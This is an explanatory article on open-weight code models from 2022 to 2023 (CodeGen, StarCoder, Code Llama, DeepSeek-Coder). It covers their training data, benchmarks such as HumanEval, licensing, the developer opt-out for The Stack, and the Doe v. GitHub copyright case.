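# Open code models, 2022 to 2023: CodeGen, StarCoder, Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder

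## Closed Codex and open CodeGen, 2021 to 2022

A code model is a language model that has been trained on large amounts of source code and can write programs. Like other language models, it assigns a probability to every token (a short piece of text or code) that might come next, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. If the text so far is an English description of a function followed by the function's first line, a likely continuation is the rest of the function. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. Larger models have billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it and train it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if its maker withholds other things. A closed model is available only through its maker's service or product.

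Between March 2022 and November 2023, four groups released open-weight code models: the software company Salesforce (CodeGen), the BigCode research project (StarCoder), Meta (Code Llama) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (DeepSeek-Coder). OpenAI's Codex, a closed model, had set the standard before them.

### Codex and its test

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained OpenAI's GPT models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on Python files from 54 million public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. The files totaled 159 GB after they removed those that looked machine-generated or had very long lines. OpenAI opened Codex to outside developers in August 2021 through an API, an interface that lets other software send a prompt and get text back (OpenAI, 2022). By May 2022 the company counted 70 applications that used it. Codex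 was also the main component of Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant.

People could use Codex to write code, but they could not study how it worked, because OpenAI kept the weights private. OpenAI also withheld the training files and did not disclose their licences, as Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *The Stack*. Outsiders could not be sure which model they were using. In *CodeGen*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) compared their models with three that OpenAI served, but did not know whether any of these was the 12-billion-parameter Codex of the 2021 paper. Some open models could write code. The best known, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters and was trained mostly on ordinary text. It solved 11.6% of the problems in OpenAI's test, against 28.8% for Codex. Training a better model cost more than most research groups could afford, which is why Nijkamp and colleagues said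 they built and released an open competitor.

The test, HumanEval, became the common benchmark for code models. In each of its 164 short Python problems, the model gets the first line of a function and a docstring, which describes what the function should do, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest. A computer then runs the result against unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, which compare the function's output with the right answer. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub is full of solutions to published exercises, and repeating a solution seen in training shows little about a model's ability. The problems vary a lot in difficulty. The largest Codex wrote a correct program nine times in ten when asked to add 1 to every number in a list, 17% of the time when asked to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% of the time when asked to undo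 a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three.

Earlier researchers had mostly scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. This is a poor measure of correctness, since two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than its correct ones did.

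A model picks its tokens partly at random, so one prompt yields a different program on each try. The HumanEval score takes account of this. It is called pass@k: the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to draw ten programs per problem and look whether any of them works, but the result then jumps about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew more programs than they needed, n = 200 for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

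pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then took the average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random draw of k programs contains no working one.

Suppose a model writes 5 programs for a problem and 2 of them pass. A single draw fails in 3 cases out of 5, so pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Of the 10 possible pairs, 3 consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Calculating pass@2 from the success rate of 0.4, as 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, gives too low a value because it allows the same failed program to be drawn twice in one pair.

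The largest Codex scored 28.8% at k = 1 and 72.3% at k = 100, but the higher figure is useful only with tests that can pick a good program out of the hundred. An autocomplete user has no such tests and sees one suggestion. The best temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, also depends on k. A low temperature suits pass@1, while a high one suits pass@100, where variety helps. Nijkamp and colleagues later tried three temperatures for each model and reported the best result, so their scores are slightly inflated, as are the Codex scores beside them.

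Chen and colleagues also found that Codex does worse as a task combines more instructions, a weakness that HumanEval's short problems mostly hide. They built artificial tasks by stringing together simple instructions, such as converting text to lowercase or deleting every third character. Each added instruction cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can program two such steps can program ten. The CodeGen paper took up much the same problem and proposed giving the model its instructions one at a time.

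### How Salesforce trained CodeGen

Salesforce released CodeGen in March 2022, in sizes of 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. The three smaller models were roughly the same sizes as existing open models, which made them easy to compare. All four had a context length of 2,048 tokens.

Each model went through three bodies of text in turn, and Salesforce kept a copy after each:

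- CodeGen-NL (for natural language) learned from The Pile, a public collection of 825 GiB of mostly English text. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) Code from GitHub makes up 7.6% of it.
- CodeGen-Multi started from CodeGen-NL and went on to code in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python, about 119 billion tokens in all, which Salesforce took from a public Google dataset called BigQuery.
- CodeGen-Mono started from CodeGen-Multi and went on to BigPython, a set of Python files under permissive licences (licences that set few conditions on copying and reuse). Salesforce compiled it from GitHub in October 2021. It holds 71.7 billion tokens.

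Nijkamp and colleagues tested every copy on HumanEval. These are the pass@1 scores, in per cent:

| Model | 350M | 2.7B | 6.1B | 16.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-NL | 2.1 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 14.2 |
| CodeGen-Multi | 6.7 | 14.5 | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| CodeGen-Mono | 12.8 | 23.7 | 26.1 | 29.3 |

At the largest size, training on code in six languages added about 4 points, and further training on Python added another 11. This brought CodeGen level with the 2021 Codex, but not with the newer models behind OpenAI's service. The choice of data could matter more than model size. CodeGen-Mono with 2.7 billion parameters beat CodeGen-Multi with 16.1 billion, and CodeGen-Multi barely improved when it grew from 6.1 to 16.1 billion.

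Some of this is to be expected, because HumanEval contains only Python. Python was about a sixth of the six-language code, so most of that training went into skills HumanEval does not measure. The table also doesn't show how much The Pile or the six-language code contributed to the final 29.3%, because every CodeGen-Mono model in the paper had already been trained on both. The English text may not have been essential. When Chen and colleagues trained Codex, they found that starting from a finished text model was faster than training from scratch but gave no better result.

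### Comments as accidental lessons

CodeGen was trained only to predict the next token, not on pairs of descriptions and matching programs, yet it could turn an English request into working code. Nijkamp and colleagues guess that this ability comes from comments in the training code, which often describe what the lines below them do. Using a comment would help a model predict those lines, so next-token prediction would also train it to follow descriptions. They call the signal noisy and weak because many files have no such comments, and some comments are wrong or misplaced. They think a model must be large and trained on a great deal of data to learn from it.

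The guess that CodeGen learned to turn descriptions into code from the comments in its training data is plausible, since comments are common in code. Kocetkov and colleagues later looked at 10,000 Python files from GitHub and found that comments and docstrings made up 18% of the volume. The CodeGen paper's own evidence is indirect and relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, with lower numbers for more predictable text. For the 16.1-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono, the descriptions of problems it solved at least once in 200 tries had an average perplexity of 3.12, compared with 3.40 for problems it never solved. The gap was wider for the smallest model, at 3.78 compared with 5.18. Nijkamp and colleagues take this to mean that a model writes better code when it understands the request better, but it could equally mean that easy problems tend to be described in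 familiar words. A more direct test would be to train a second model on the same code without the comments, which the paper does not do.

### The Multi-Turn Programming Benchmark

If the model learned to follow descriptions from comments between pieces of code, it might handle a request better as alternating English and code than as one long paragraph. To test this, four CodeGen researchers wrote the 115 problems of the Multi-Turn Programming Benchmark without looking anything up online. Each problem breaks a task into at least three steps, and no single step may reveal the whole task.

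One of the simpler problems in the file that Salesforce published is about converting time. The model must first write a function that turns minutes into seconds, then one that turns hours into seconds, and finally code that prints the total seconds in, say, 2 hours and 13 minutes. It writes code after each step, with all the earlier steps and its own earlier code in view. The benchmark then joins the pieces, runs them and checks whether the program prints 7,980. HumanEval's tests can call a function by its name, but here the model chooses its own names, so the test values are written into the steps and the last step always requires the program to print the result. Each problem comes with five sets of values, and Nijkamp and colleagues sampled 40 programs for each set.

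The largest CodeGen-Mono passed 47.3% of the time, CodeGen-NL 30.3% and CodeGen-Multi 26.3%. The paper concludes that scores on the benchmark rise with model size and the amount of code in the training data. Most of the results fit that conclusion, but CodeGen-Multi scored lower than CodeGen-NL despite training on more code, and the paper does not discuss this exception.

For the comparison that mattered most to them, they joined all the steps of each problem into a single prompt and gave it to the same CodeGen-Mono models:

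| CodeGen-Mono | All steps at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | 5.8% | 17.0% |
| 2.7B | 25.4% | 38.7% |
| 6.1B | 28.5% | 43.5% |
| 16.1B | 38.7% | 47.3% |

The gain is large at every model size, though it vanished for the two largest models on problems that they mostly solved anyway. The experiment is fairly clean, since the instructions are the same in both columns and only their delivery differs. It supports the narrow claim that these models followed a list of instructions better when they could write the code for each one before reading the next.

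This does not show that a programmer would do better to split up every request. The benchmark does not allow any single step to state the whole task, and the paper gives "Perform linear regression on x and y" as an example of a step that would break this rule. Linear regression is one of the 115 problems, but the benchmark splits it into nine small steps. The models in the left-hand column therefore received a long string of small instructions, which is not how most people would write the request if they could send only one message. The benchmark is not a conversation either, although the first version of the paper had "conversational" in its title. The steps are fixed in advance, and nobody reads the code and objects. In one problem, the largest model was told to store 100 as a string but stored it as a number, which made the next step fail. A person reading the code would probably have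 caught the mistake.

The paper also reports that requests had lower perplexity when given step by step than in a single prompt, and interprets this as a sign that the model understood them better. The formulas in the appendix make this evidence look weak. The single-prompt figure includes the improbability of both the program and the instructions but is divided by the length of the instructions alone, so it would be higher regardless of what the model understood. This may be only a misprint, and the pass rates do not depend on the perplexity calculation.

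### What Salesforce released

Salesforce released twelve sets of CodeGen weights, one for each combination of model size and training stage. In an early version of the CodeGen repository, Salesforce provided the weights with the code needed to run them, and said that the training code would follow. It later released the training code as JAXformer, a library that splits the training of a large model across many of Google's TPU chips. The repository also contains the benchmark, including its problems and answers.

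The licence for this first generation of CodeGen is BSD 3-Clause, dated 2022. Salesforce's *codegen-16B-mono*, the download page for the largest Python model, lists the same licence for the weights. This permissive licence lets people use, change and pass on the work, including commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice and warranty disclaimer and do not use Salesforce's name to promote what they make. Two later additions to the repository can mislead visitors today. One is the current top-level licence, Apache 2.0, which is also permissive and which Salesforce adopted in 2023 when it added successor models. The other is a notice that the release is "for research purposes only". *Salesforce AI Ethics Disclaimer 2025*, an entry in ScanCode LicenseDB's catalogue of licence texts, dates that notice to 2025, so people who downloaded CodeGen in 2022 did so without it. It is unclear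 whether the notice withdraws any right granted by the BSD licence, but the licence file itself contains no such limit.

Salesforce released CodeGen's weights but not BigPython, the 217 GiB of Python that raised the largest model's score from 18.3% to 29.3%. The Pile and Google's BigQuery code are public, so another group could more or less repeat the training as far as CodeGen-Multi. People can use, examine and build on the model with the weights alone, which was probably what most groups needed, since few could afford to train 16 billion parameters from scratch. They would still need the data to find out why the model turned out as it did.

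A written description of BigPython is a weak substitute for the dataset itself. The paper gives Salesforce's filtering rules, which, together with the removal of exact copies, reduced the raw files from 5,558 GiB to 217 GiB. But it does not list the repositories or explain how Salesforce established that their licences were permissive, and small decisions about data can change scores considerably. When Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on their own Python files, removing near-copies, which Salesforce did not do, raised pass@100 on HumanEval from 27% to 37%. A group that rebuilt BigPython from the description and got a different score would not know whether the data or the training caused the difference.

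The missing data also makes CodeGen's HumanEval scores harder to interpret, because nobody outside Salesforce can check how many copies of the test problems the model saw in training. OpenAI collected the files for Codex in May 2020, before HumanEval existed. Salesforce collected BigPython in October 2021, three months after OpenAI had published the problems with their solutions, and the preparation steps in the paper do not include a search for them. Kocetkov and colleagues, who began downloading GitHub repositories a month later, found HumanEval problems in about 300 of their Python files. The copies made hardly any difference to the scores of their small models. They suspected that small models memorise little, so the result is less reassuring for a model with 16 billion parameters.

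## The Stack and StarCoder: permissively licensed code and a developer opt-out

BigCode published its training data as well as its models, so outsiders could check details that Salesforce had not disclosed. The project began with a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of the software company ServiceNow and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies announced it in September 2022 and invited other researchers to join. By May 2023 it had 675 participants. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) gives the technical goal as an open model that matches Codex. BigCode also wanted to let programmers decide whether models could learn from their code.

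### How BigCode built The Stack

The dataset, called The Stack, came out on 27 October 2022. To find code for it, Kocetkov and colleagues collected the 221 million repository names that appeared between January 2015 and March 2022 in GHArchive, a public log of GitHub activity. They downloaded 137 million of the repositories; owners had deleted some of the others or made them private. The downloads held 51.8 billion files, but only about a tenth were unique, and the team kept one copy of each.

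| Stage | Volume | Files |
|---|---|---|
| All unique files kept | 92.4 TB | 5.28 billion |
| 30 popular programming languages, any licence | 29.6 TB | 1.63 billion |
| Permissive licences only | 3.1 TB | 317 million |
| After removing near-copies | 1.45 TB | 195 million |

The licence filter removed most of the code. GHArchive lists a licence only if the repository's owner selected one on GitHub's website, as the owners of 26 million repositories had. For the rest, the team ran a program that looks for licence files and guesses which licence each one contains. The team detected no licence in about 82% of all repositories, and by default copyright law gives other people no right to copy code without a licence. MIT was the most common licence, at 9.6%, followed by Apache 2.0 at 2.7%.

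A repository counted as permissive only if the best guess for every licence file in it was a permissive licence. Kocetkov and colleagues left out copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require derived works to carry the same terms, because people who use them had objected most strongly to training on their code. The filter affected languages unevenly, keeping about half of the Rust code by volume but only about 1% of the SQL.

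The Stack included some code that should have been left out. The same file often sits in many repositories, and the team kept it if at least one of them had a permissive licence. This rule keeps MIT code that someone copied into a GPL project, but it also lets in GPL code that someone wrongly copied into an MIT project. The team also mistakenly included the MPL, LGPL and EPL in its first list of permissive licences. These are weak copyleft licences, which require people to share their changes to the licensed code but let them combine it with code under other terms. The team learned of the error after finishing its experiments and removed the files, but didn't repeat the experiments because less than 0.5% of the permissive Python was affected. It also switched to a list of permissive licences from an outside group, the Blue Oak Council. Version 1.1, released in December 2022, covered 193 licences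 and 358 languages, and the dataset had grown to 6.4 TB.

### Finding near-copies

Programmers often copy a file and change a few lines, so removing exact copies still leaves a lot of repetition. Near-deduplication removes files that are almost copies of others. Kocetkov and colleagues treated each file as a set of words and measured how similar two files, A and B, are by their Jaccard similarity:

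J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two files is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The team counted two files as near-copies if their similarity was above 0.85. Two files with 100 distinct words each would count if they shared 95 (95/105, or about 0.90), but not if they shared 90 (90/110, or about 0.82).

Comparing every pair among 317 million files would take about 50 quadrillion comparisons. A technique called MinHash makes each comparison fast. A hash function turns every word into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same word, and the computer keeps only the smallest number for each file. Two files have the same smallest number when the word with the smallest number across both files is one they share, and the chance of that equals their Jaccard similarity. The team repeated this with 256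 different hash functions, so the share of matching numbers gives a good estimate of the similarity. A second technique, locality-sensitive hashing, reduces the number of comparisons by dividing each file's 256 numbers into blocks and comparing only files whose numbers match across a whole block. From each cluster of near-copies, the team kept enough files that every file it removed still had a near-copy in the dataset. Deduplication removed 39% of the files and 54% of the volume.

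### What the licence filter cost

Kocetkov and colleagues then trained models with 350 million parameters from scratch on different selections of Python. They gave each model 236 billion tokens. The HumanEval scores, in per cent, were:

| Model or training data | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licences | 11.0 | 27.2 |
| Permissive licences, near-copies removed | 13.9 | 37.0 |
| All licences | 13.1 | 36.7 |
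| All licences, near-copies removed | 16.6 | 44.0 |
| Codex, 300M | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| CodeGen-Mono, 350M | 12.8 | 35.2 |

A model trained only on permissively licensed code, with near-copies removed, matched the small Codex and CodeGen models. A model trained on cleaned-up code under all licences scored 7 points higher at pass@100 and almost 3 points higher at pass@1. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. When the team repeated two runs without the files that contained HumanEval problems, pass@100 moved by 1 to 1.5 points, in opposite directions, so the 7-point gap is probably more than chance.

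The gap may come from permissive code being less varied rather than worse. Before near-deduplication, the Python files under all licences came to 738 GB, compared with 191 GB under permissive ones. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so training on the smaller dataset repeated the same files more often. The gap could be larger for bigger models, which can learn more from varied code. StarCoder, which BigCode trained on permissive code the following year, matched one of OpenAI's older Codex models, so the restriction did not rule out a competitive model. Nobody trained a second StarCoder on code under all licences, so the restriction's effect at that size is unknown.

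### How programmers could opt out

BigCode's opt-out, a procedure for removing code that the dataset already includes, dates from the first version of The Stack. Programmers could look themselves up with an online tool called "Am I in The Stack". Someone who found their code there and wanted it out had to:

1. fill in a form with their GitHub username and the email address they used for their code;
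2. accept an invitation to a private BigCode repository;
3. open an issue (a post in a repository's discussion tracker) there asking for removal, which proved that they controlled the account;
4. wait for BigCode to check the request by hand and drop all their public repositories from the next release.

BigCode simplified the opt-out process on 20 March 2023, when it released version 1.2. The tool now gave programmers a link that prepared the request on GitHub, which let anyone already logged in send it in two clicks and let BigCode automatically check that the username matched the owner's. According to The Turing Way's *bigcode casestudy*, people could also choose which repositories to withdraw and include their commits (recorded changes to code) and issues. BigCode keeps a record of the requests so that it can leave the code out of later versions. Anyone who downloads The Stack must agree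 to move to the newest usable version.

Few people used the opt-out before StarCoder. *SantaCoder* (2023), BigCode's paper on a smaller, earlier model, reports that nine people had asked for removal by 31 October 2022, four days after The Stack's release. The licence filter had already excluded 161 of their 299 repositories. By the time BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data in early 2023, 44 people had asked. Requests continued after that, and Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* listed 1,664 issues in the opt-out repository in February 2026. One person can open several issues, but most of the requests must have come too late for StarCoder.

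The figure of 44 does not show that everyone else consented, because programmers had to hear about the dataset before they could opt out, and the lookup tool had been public for only about three months. Some who opted out said that BigCode should have asked first, or that it was unfair to use their code without paying. Others worried about legal liability if someone traced a model's output back to them, thought their code was too poor to learn from, or had left personal information in it.

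BigCode also held interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe. Most felt neutral or positive about training models on their permissively licensed code. They liked the tool, and none wanted to opt out. But BigCode recruited participants through the Alan Turing Institute, a related handbook project and two events on open data and the internet, so they were probably friendlier to the project than programmers in general.

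Opt-in would have produced a much smaller dataset, since most owners would never have answered. Defenders of the opt-out can also argue that a permissive licence already invites reuse. Someone made this argument in *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a thread on the NixOS software project's forum, asking why anyone who objected would contribute to a project under the MIT licence. Hughes and colleagues concede, however, that many programmers chose their licences before code models became an issue. The person who started the thread had contributed code to NixOS but could not withdraw it, because only a repository's owner can do that.

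Opting out may not remove all of an owner's code from The Stack, because permissive licences let others copy it into their own repositories, and those copies stay when the original is removed. Opting out also doesn't change models already trained on the code, so a programmer who opted out in June 2023 could keep their code out of later datasets but not out of StarCoder. Hughes and colleagues describe removing specific information from trained weights as an open technical problem.

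The same problem came up with version 2 in 2024. BigCode now took its files from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) suggests that references to the archive could help make the supply of training data more ethical. A programmer who posts as arborelia disagreed in *Legal issue(s)*, complaining that version 2 contained copyrighted code with no licence, which version 1 had excluded. According to the lookup tool, version 2.1 no longer contained arborelia's repositories, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which did contain them and which BigCode had used to train StarCoder2. Version 3, which Hugging Face collected directly from GitHub, still relies on opt-out, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

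### Training StarCoder

BigCode released StarCoder on 4 May 2023. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes two models with 15.5 billion parameters each. StarCoderBase was trained on 1 trillion tokens, and StarCoder is the same model trained on another 35 billion tokens of Python.

The team chose 86 of the languages in The Stack and left out Swift by mistake. Eighteen volunteers checked samples of 300 file types for normal code written by people, and the team dropped 36 types as a result. It added GitHub discussions, records of code changes, and notebooks that mix code with text. The final collection was about 800 GB, so a trillion tokens meant roughly four passes through it. The team also searched for test problems, which Salesforce had not reported doing for CodeGen, and removed 558 Python files that overlapped with HumanEval or other benchmarks. Training took 320,256 GPU-hours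 on 512 GPUs, or about 26 days if all of them ran without a break.

StarCoder's context length is 8,192 tokens, four times CodeGen's. To test whether the longer context helped, Li and colleagues had StarCoderBase predict the same 1,000-token passages given either the previous 1,000 tokens or the previous 7,000. Perplexity was lower with the longer context in all ten languages tested, for example falling from 2.01 to 1.79 in C++.

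StarCoder can also fill a gap in the middle of a file. CodeGen could only continue a text from its end, but programmers often add code above existing lines, which can help predict what is missing. StarCoder was trained with fill-in-the-middle, a method from researchers at OpenAI that changes only the training data. In about half of the code files, the BigCode team cut the text at two points and moved the middle part to the end, with special markers between the pieces. In half of these rearranged files, the team also put the text after the gap first, so that the middle part directly followed the text it continues. The model still predicted one token after another, but when it reached the middle part, its input already included the text on both sides. A code editor can arrange a programmer's file in the same way, with the cursor as the gap, and the model then writes the missing code.

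Seeing the text after a gap does not always help a model fill it. StarCoder solved about a quarter of the 1,000 data-science problems in the DS-1000 benchmark with or without that text.

### Personal data, attribution and the licence

Public code contains names, email addresses, passwords and secret keys that give access to online services. A model trained on this code can repeat them, so BigCode tried to remove them before training. It paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark such details in 12,000 files, and used their labels to train a small detection model. This model did little better than ordinary search patterns at finding email addresses, but 62% of the strings it flagged as keys were really keys, compared with fewer than 4% for the search patterns. It still missed about a fifth of the keys in the test files. BigCode replaced the details it found with placeholders, but left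 usernames in place because the model detected them too poorly.

StarCoder's training data also lost many names needed for attribution because of the redaction. The detection model could not reliably tell private names from those that authors put in licence notices to get credit, so the team treated both alike.

BigCode tried to make up for this with tools that trace a model's output back to its source. The first quickly checks whether any 50-character string in the output also occurs in the training data. It needs only 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the data, but sometimes reports a match that does not exist. If it finds a match, the user can search a full index for the original file and repository, and then follow its licence. The tools help only if the user runs them, and they do not distinguish a routine snippet that thousands of people have written from one person's original work. Because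 the quick check looks for exact strings, it can also miss code that the model has copied with new variable names.

StarCoder's weights come under the OpenRAIL-M licence. It lets people use, change and share the model without paying, including in commercial products, but forbids certain uses, such as producing malware or spreading personal information to harm someone. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include similar restrictions and keep its documentation. As critics often point out, this is not open source, because an open-source licence may not restrict what people use the software for. The licence is therefore stricter than the BSD licence that Salesforce chose for CodeGen, even though BigCode disclosed far more about how it built its model. It is also hard to say how much protection the restrictions offer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is nearly impossible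 to take back released weights, so a person who ignores the licence can keep using the model.

### The copyright dispute and Doe v. GitHub

Whether developers need permission to train on public code is still disputed. Some programmers and lawyers argue that a model is a derivative work of its training data, so the model and its output must follow the code's licences. Others argue that exceptions to copyright, such as fair use in the United States, cover training. If models are derivative works, the licence filter does not fully protect BigCode, because MIT and many other permissive licences require copies to include the author's copyright notice, and a model that reproduces someone's function will not necessarily add one. If an exception covers training, the filter was legally unnecessary, though it still respected the wishes of programmers who chose copyleft. Hughes and colleagues write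 that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause, but MIT has one, and elsewhere they tell users of The Stack to follow such clauses.

Attribution is also the subject of the main lawsuit over code models. In 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without their names or licence terms. They relied on section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name. Judge Jon Tigar ruled against them on this claim in June 2024, and they appealed. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in December 2024 to take the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case*, 2025). The question on appeal is whether the law applies only to identical copies, according to *Doe 1 v. Github*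 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World).

On 16 September 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), Judge Eric Miller accepted that the programmers faced a real enough risk of harm to sue. But he held that Copilot creates a new work that never had their names in it, rather than removing the names from an existing copy of their code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the decision a big win for internet users and programmers in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026). The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations had supported the programmers who sued.

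The ruling is narrower than that reaction suggests. The court did not decide whether training on copyrighted code is fair use, because by the time of the appeal the complaint contained only the claim under section 1202(b) and two claims for breach of contract. It also declined to consider the programmers' "input" theory, which concerns training rather than Copilot's output, because they had forfeited it. A decision on that theory could also have mattered to BigCode, because its redaction removed names from licence notices. The two contract claims were not part of the appeal and remain with the district court.

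## Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder: open weights, unreleased training data

Meta released Code Llama on 24 August 2023, and DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-Coder that November. Both companies let people download the models and use them commercially. Neither company published the code it trained its models on, and unlike BigCode, neither described a way for programmers to keep their code out of the training data.

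### Starting from a general model

Meta built Code Llama on Llama 2, a general language model released a month earlier. Llama 2 had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, of which only 80 billion were code. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports further training on another 500 billion tokens. Of these, 85% were code, 8% were text about code, such as questions and answers containing snippets, and 7% were ordinary text, which helped the model retain its natural language ability. The code totaled 859 GB, so training went through it about twice.

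Meta released Code Llama in 2023 with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Each size came as a base model, an instruct model and a Python version trained on 100 billion more tokens, three quarters of them Python. On 29 January 2024, Meta added a 70-billion-parameter model trained on twice as many tokens as the smaller ones. The current version of the paper lists the 70-billion-parameter model's scores beside the older ones, so readers can easily mistake them for 2023 results.

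To find out whether starting from Llama 2 helped, Meta trained another 7-billion-parameter model of the same design from scratch on the same mix of data. It compared the two models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. After 500 billion tokens, the new model had reached the loss that Code Llama had reached 240 billion tokens earlier, and the gap had grown during training. OpenAI had found with Codex that starting from an existing language model sped up training but did not improve the final model. The losses of Meta's two models, however, showed no sign of converging within 500 billion tokens.

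The comparison leaves out the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2. The method therefore takes little compute only for someone who already has a good general model. After July 2023 that included almost anyone, because Meta had released Llama 2's weights too.

DeepSeek first trained its code models from scratch, then adopted Meta's approach of starting from a general model. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also describes version 1.5, made by training DeepSeek's general 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens, 70% of them source code. It was slightly worse at programming than the from-scratch model of about the same size, but much better at other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, the base model's score rose from 36.6% to 49.1%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the best code models are built on strong general ones, because programmers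 make requests in ordinary language. Their coding scores don't really support this. The new training data also contained more mathematics and ordinary text, which may explain part of the improvement on other tasks.

### Longer inputs

Llama 2 has a context length of 4,096 tokens, which is too short for many source files, let alone several at once. To extend this limit for Code Llama, Meta changed how the model encodes each token's position.

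When the model predicts a token, it compares vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the tokens so far, to work out which of them matter. Llama 2 encodes position by rotating these vectors. It splits each one into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point on a plane and turns it around the origin. In a vector of length d, pair number i of the token at position n turns by the angle

n · θ^(−2i/d)

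where θ, the base, is 10,000 in Llama 2. Two tokens that are far apart have turned by very different amounts, and the comparison depends only on the distance between them. On average, the model pays less attention to a token the further away it is.

Meta raised the base to 1,000,000, which slows the rotation. For a pair in the middle of the vector, where i = d/4, the angle per token falls from 1/100 of a radian to 1/1,000, so the pair completes a circle in about 6,300 tokens instead of 630. Distant tokens lose less of their influence, and the model can learn to use them. Meta then trained the models briefly on sequences of 16,384 tokens.

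Changing the base and training on longer sequences were both necessary. Rozière and colleagues hid a short function that returns a two-digit number in a long stretch of Python, then prompted the model for the number. When the function was at the start of 8,000 tokens of code, an early version of the 7-billion-parameter model never retrieved the number with either change alone. The released model, which had both, retrieved it every time.

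Meta advertised stable output from Code Llama with up to 100,000 tokens of context. Perplexity kept falling well beyond 16,384 tokens, but the models did not reliably find particular details in inputs that long. At 24,000 tokens, the 34-billion-parameter model found a number hidden in a function 81% of the time when the function was at the start, and never when it was a fifth of the way in. DeepSeek raised the base used in its position encoding to 100,000 and compressed the position numbers by a factor of four. In theory this allows 64,000 tokens, but Guo and colleagues recommend staying within 16,000.

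### Exercises written by models

To make the instruct models, Meta needed examples of requests with good answers. The dialogues it had collected for Llama 2 contained little code, and professional developers are expensive to hire. The team therefore had its models write the examples:

1. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote 62,000 questions in the style of a job interview. About 52,000 remained after the team removed exact duplicates.
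2. The smallest Code Llama wrote unit tests for each question.
3. The same model wrote ten Python solutions to each question.
4. A computer ran the tests, and the team kept the first solution that passed, together with its question and tests.

This left about 14,000 examples. The team used the smallest model because ten of its attempts made better use of computing time than fewer attempts by the 34-billion-parameter model.

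A solution could pass its tests and still be wrong, because the same model wrote both and could misread a question the same way twice. The procedure also favors questions that a small model can already solve. The models may have learned more from the exercises about how to present an answer than about how to program. On MBPP, another benchmark of short Python tasks, the exercises raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20.4% to 40.2% when the prompt contained no worked examples. When the prompt included three worked examples, which show the expected format, the gain was only 3 points. The smallest model gained almost nothing either way.

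### Training on whole repositories

DeepSeek-Coder came in sizes of 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained each on 2 trillion tokens, of which 87% were code, 10% English text about code and 3% Chinese articles. The code totaled 798 GB, about as much as StarCoder's data, so training probably repeated it around seven times.

Earlier code models were trained on one file at a time, although a program is usually split across many files that use each other's functions. Guo and colleagues joined the files of each repository into one training text, with each file placed after the files it depends on. They found the dependencies by searching for the commands that load other files, such as "import" in Python and "include" in C.

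DeepSeek's program orders the files in a repository so that, where possible, each file comes after the ones it imports. Suppose a small online shop has three Python files, where prices.py calculates tax, cart.py imports prices.py, and checkout.py imports both. The program counts how many of the other files each one imports, which gives zero for prices.py, one for cart.py and two for checkout.py. It places the file with the lowest count, prices.py, first and subtracts one from the count of every file that imports it. Now cart.py has the lowest count, so it comes next, and checkout.py goes last. In alphabetical order, the model would have had to predict calls to the tax function before the function appeared. If prices.py also imported cart.py, no order would work for both files, but the program would still finish because it takes the lowest count even when that is not zero. A comment at the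 top of each file gives its path in the repository.

DeepSeek also compared whole repositories when removing near-copies, and kept or dropped each one as a unit. BigCode had compared individual files, which can leave a repository missing files that also appear in other repositories. The drawback of DeepSeek's method is that a file copied into a thousand otherwise different projects stays in the data a thousand times.

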